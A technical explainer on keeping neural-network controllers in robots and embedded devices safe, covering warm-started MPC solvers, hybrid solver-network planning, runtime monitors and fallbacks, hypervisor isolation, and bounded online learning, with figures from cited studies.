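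Starting the solver from a neural network's guess can save a lot of time. In *Warm-starting active-set solvers using graph neural networks* (2025), the network made the solver about five times as fast on the largest problems, and its own running time was negligible. *AHEAD* (2026), which applies warm starts to large linear optimization problems, states that they save time only if producing the guess and solving from it together take less time than solving from scratch. In MPC, the network also has to save more time than starting from the previous plan shifted by one step, which takes almost no computation to produce.

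*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a warm start does not guarantee that the changed problem still has a feasible solution. It may not shorten the time reserved for the solver either. If one bad guess in 10,000 makes the solver take as long as before, only the average time improves, not the worst case. If designers cap the number of solver steps, they have to check that the unfinished answer is usable.

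The network can also propose a whole plan for the device to check. Checking a plan takes less computation than searching for one. In their work on certified controllers, Alsmeier and colleagues cite a method that validates each proposal at run time and uses a fallback from the MPC scheme if the proposal fails.

*Neural Horizon Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Savchenko and Findeisen, 2024) splits the plan between a solver and a neural network. In its simulation, a cart swings a pendulum upright, and each plan has 30 steps of 20 milliseconds. The solver calculates the first eight steps exactly. A network with three hidden layers of 32 units then takes the state after step eight and predicts the other 22 states, so the solver can estimate the cost of the whole plan while choosing only the first few commands. The table gives average times on a desktop computer. The cost in the table measures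 how well the controller did over the whole run, and lower is better.

| Controller | Time per command | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, 30 steps | 160 ms | 105.23 | Pendulum balanced |
| Solver, 8 steps | 63 ms | 203.67 | No solution after 1.38 s |
| Solver, 8 steps, and network, 22 steps | 53 ms | 103.51–107.22 | Pendulum balanced |
| Network alone | 0.09 ms | 104.39–106.08 | Pendulum balanced, but most of the networks broke the force limit |

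The hybrid ran three times as fast as the full solver but took almost 600 times as long as the network alone. Even on a desktop computer, it took 53 milliseconds, which would be too long for a controller that must issue a new command every 20 milliseconds. However, the hybrid used a general-purpose solver, and one written for small chips might be much faster.

The extra time secures part of the original guarantee. The solver enforces the equations and limits for the first eight steps, so every command it returns respects the force limit, however bad the network's predictions are. The guarantee that a solution will still exist at the next step holds only if the network's error stays below a fixed bound in every state, which the team assumes but has not proved. Clipping the network's output, without the solver, would have enforced only the force limit.

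### When the protection fails

A monitor may fail on the same inputs as the network. If each misses 10% of obstacles, both miss 1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same obstacles, in which case the monitor catches nothing the network missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of learned components tend to share faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors makes this less likely.

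A simple monitor can still share a sensor with the network. Nesti and colleagues also tested a rover that drives along a corridor. Its network and monitor both use distances from the same LiDAR, so false LiDAR signals could mislead both. The researchers recommend a separate check for sensor faults. For example, the device could compare its wheel speed with the change in its distance to a wall. If the measured wheel speed is 1 metre a second towards the wall but the measured distance does not shrink, at least one of the sensors is wrong.

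The fallback may also have no safe action left. A rover that moves at 2 metres a second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs

2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 metres

to stop. It travels another 0.2 metres if its monitor reacts after 100 milliseconds. If a box falls 0.4 metres in front of it, no controller can prevent the collision by braking. The only remedy is to act earlier, for instance by driving more slowly wherever the sensors cannot see far. Nesti and colleagues' monitor does this in stages. It limits the speed to 1.5 metres a second in an outer zone around the rover and to 1 in a closer one, then stops the rover if something comes closer still. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

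In a safety filter, the same problem appears when the optimization has no solution. The filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) may break its safety rule at a penalty, so it can return a command even when no command is safe. This is better than returning nothing, but the command is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

Designers can avoid many of these failures by making the monitor more cautious, but they lose some of the network's benefit. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents by preventing it from lifting the bag at all. Biondi and colleagues warn that an overcautious monitor can make the network ineffective.

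False alarms have a similar effect. Suppose a controller runs 1,000 times a second with TERMon's false-alarm rate, and each flag hands control to the fallback for half a second. The network would have control only 0.6% of the time, because it needs the last 500 checks to have raised no flag. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that requiring four flags out of six would reduce false alarms to about one in 9.2 million inferences, or one every two and a half hours for this controller. It would still detect the least obvious of their harmful weight faults within 12 inferences 93.6% of the time. Again, this assumes that flags are independent.

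### Isolating the network

A monitor cannot protect the device if the network's software can overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processor time. Large networks often need an operating system such as Linux and complex drivers, any of which may crash or give an attacker a way in. A hypervisor is a small program that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own share of the memory and processor. Biondi and colleagues put the network in one virtual machine and the monitor and trusted controller in another. Only the second can operate the motors. If everything in the first virtual machine fails, the second should still be able to keep the device safe.

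Nesti and colleagues built this arrangement with a commercial hypervisor called CLARE. Three of the seven authors declare financial ties to the company behind it. For the pendulum, they assigned three processor cores to Linux and the network, and one to the safety software. The hypervisor also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth to limit how much a busy network can slow the trusted controller. On the rover, more than 99% of messages between the two halves completed the round trip within 10 microseconds.

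To imitate an attack, the team doubled the speeds that the rover's network commanded. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls, but the monitor reduced the rover's speed each time, and the rover finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop. The test covered only one kind of interference and did not include an attempt to break out of the virtual machine.

Isolation also needs a bigger computer. The pendulum's safety software alone had 256 MB of memory, more than 1,000 times as much as the Crazyflie drone. On a small microcontroller, engineers may have to add a second chip or use the memory protection that some chips provide to keep the network from accessing the monitor's data. A small network converted to plain C code, such as the one in the racing car, needs no operating system, which leaves much less to isolate.

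### Changing the weights during operation

Devices that continue to learn can adapt to worn parts or ageing sensors, but earlier tests and proofs no longer cover them, as with any retrained network. A monitor based on the network's internal values may also become unreliable, because new weights change which values are normal. If a sensor drifts, the network may learn to treat the sensor's false readings as correct, and an attacker who can influence the inputs may be able to gradually retrain it. In a controller, the network's own commands determine which states it encounters, so it can lose the ability to handle emergencies that have not occurred for months.

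Designers can reduce these risks by letting only a small part of the command adapt. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) adds a small network to a PID controller, a standard controller that reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The network's contribution is

correction = ρ_max × tanh(network output),

so it never exceeds ρ_max. If the PID controller commands 0.6 and ρ_max is 0.1, the final command stays between 0.5 and 0.7, whatever the weights become. At the start of training the correction is zero, and the device behaves exactly like the tuned PID controller. The paper guarantees an improvement only for a sufficiently small first training step. It does not guarantee that many steps will help, or that the result will suit a different machine.

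A bounded correction can still cause harm if it pushes in the same direction for long enough. But robust MPC allows for such command errors, so if the original controller tolerates errors of up to 0.1, the machine stays within its limits even if the network learns something useless.

Another approach is to adapt the model inside a safety filter. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) describes a filter that learns the unknown part of a vehicle's motion as the vehicle moves, along with a bound on how wrong the estimate may be. The filter updated the control 1,000 times a second, and the vehicle reached its goals. With two more cautious versions of the filter, the vehicle stayed within its safety limits but did not reach all of its goals, and one of those versions never switched off. Learning made the filter less restrictive, but its safety depends on the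 error bound being correct.

Nesti and colleagues suggest that their architecture would allow a network to train on the real machine while the trusted controller prevents accidents, although they have not tested this. The designers would have to count every intervention by the controller as a failure in training. Otherwise, the network's worst commands would have no consequences, and it could learn to rely on the controller.
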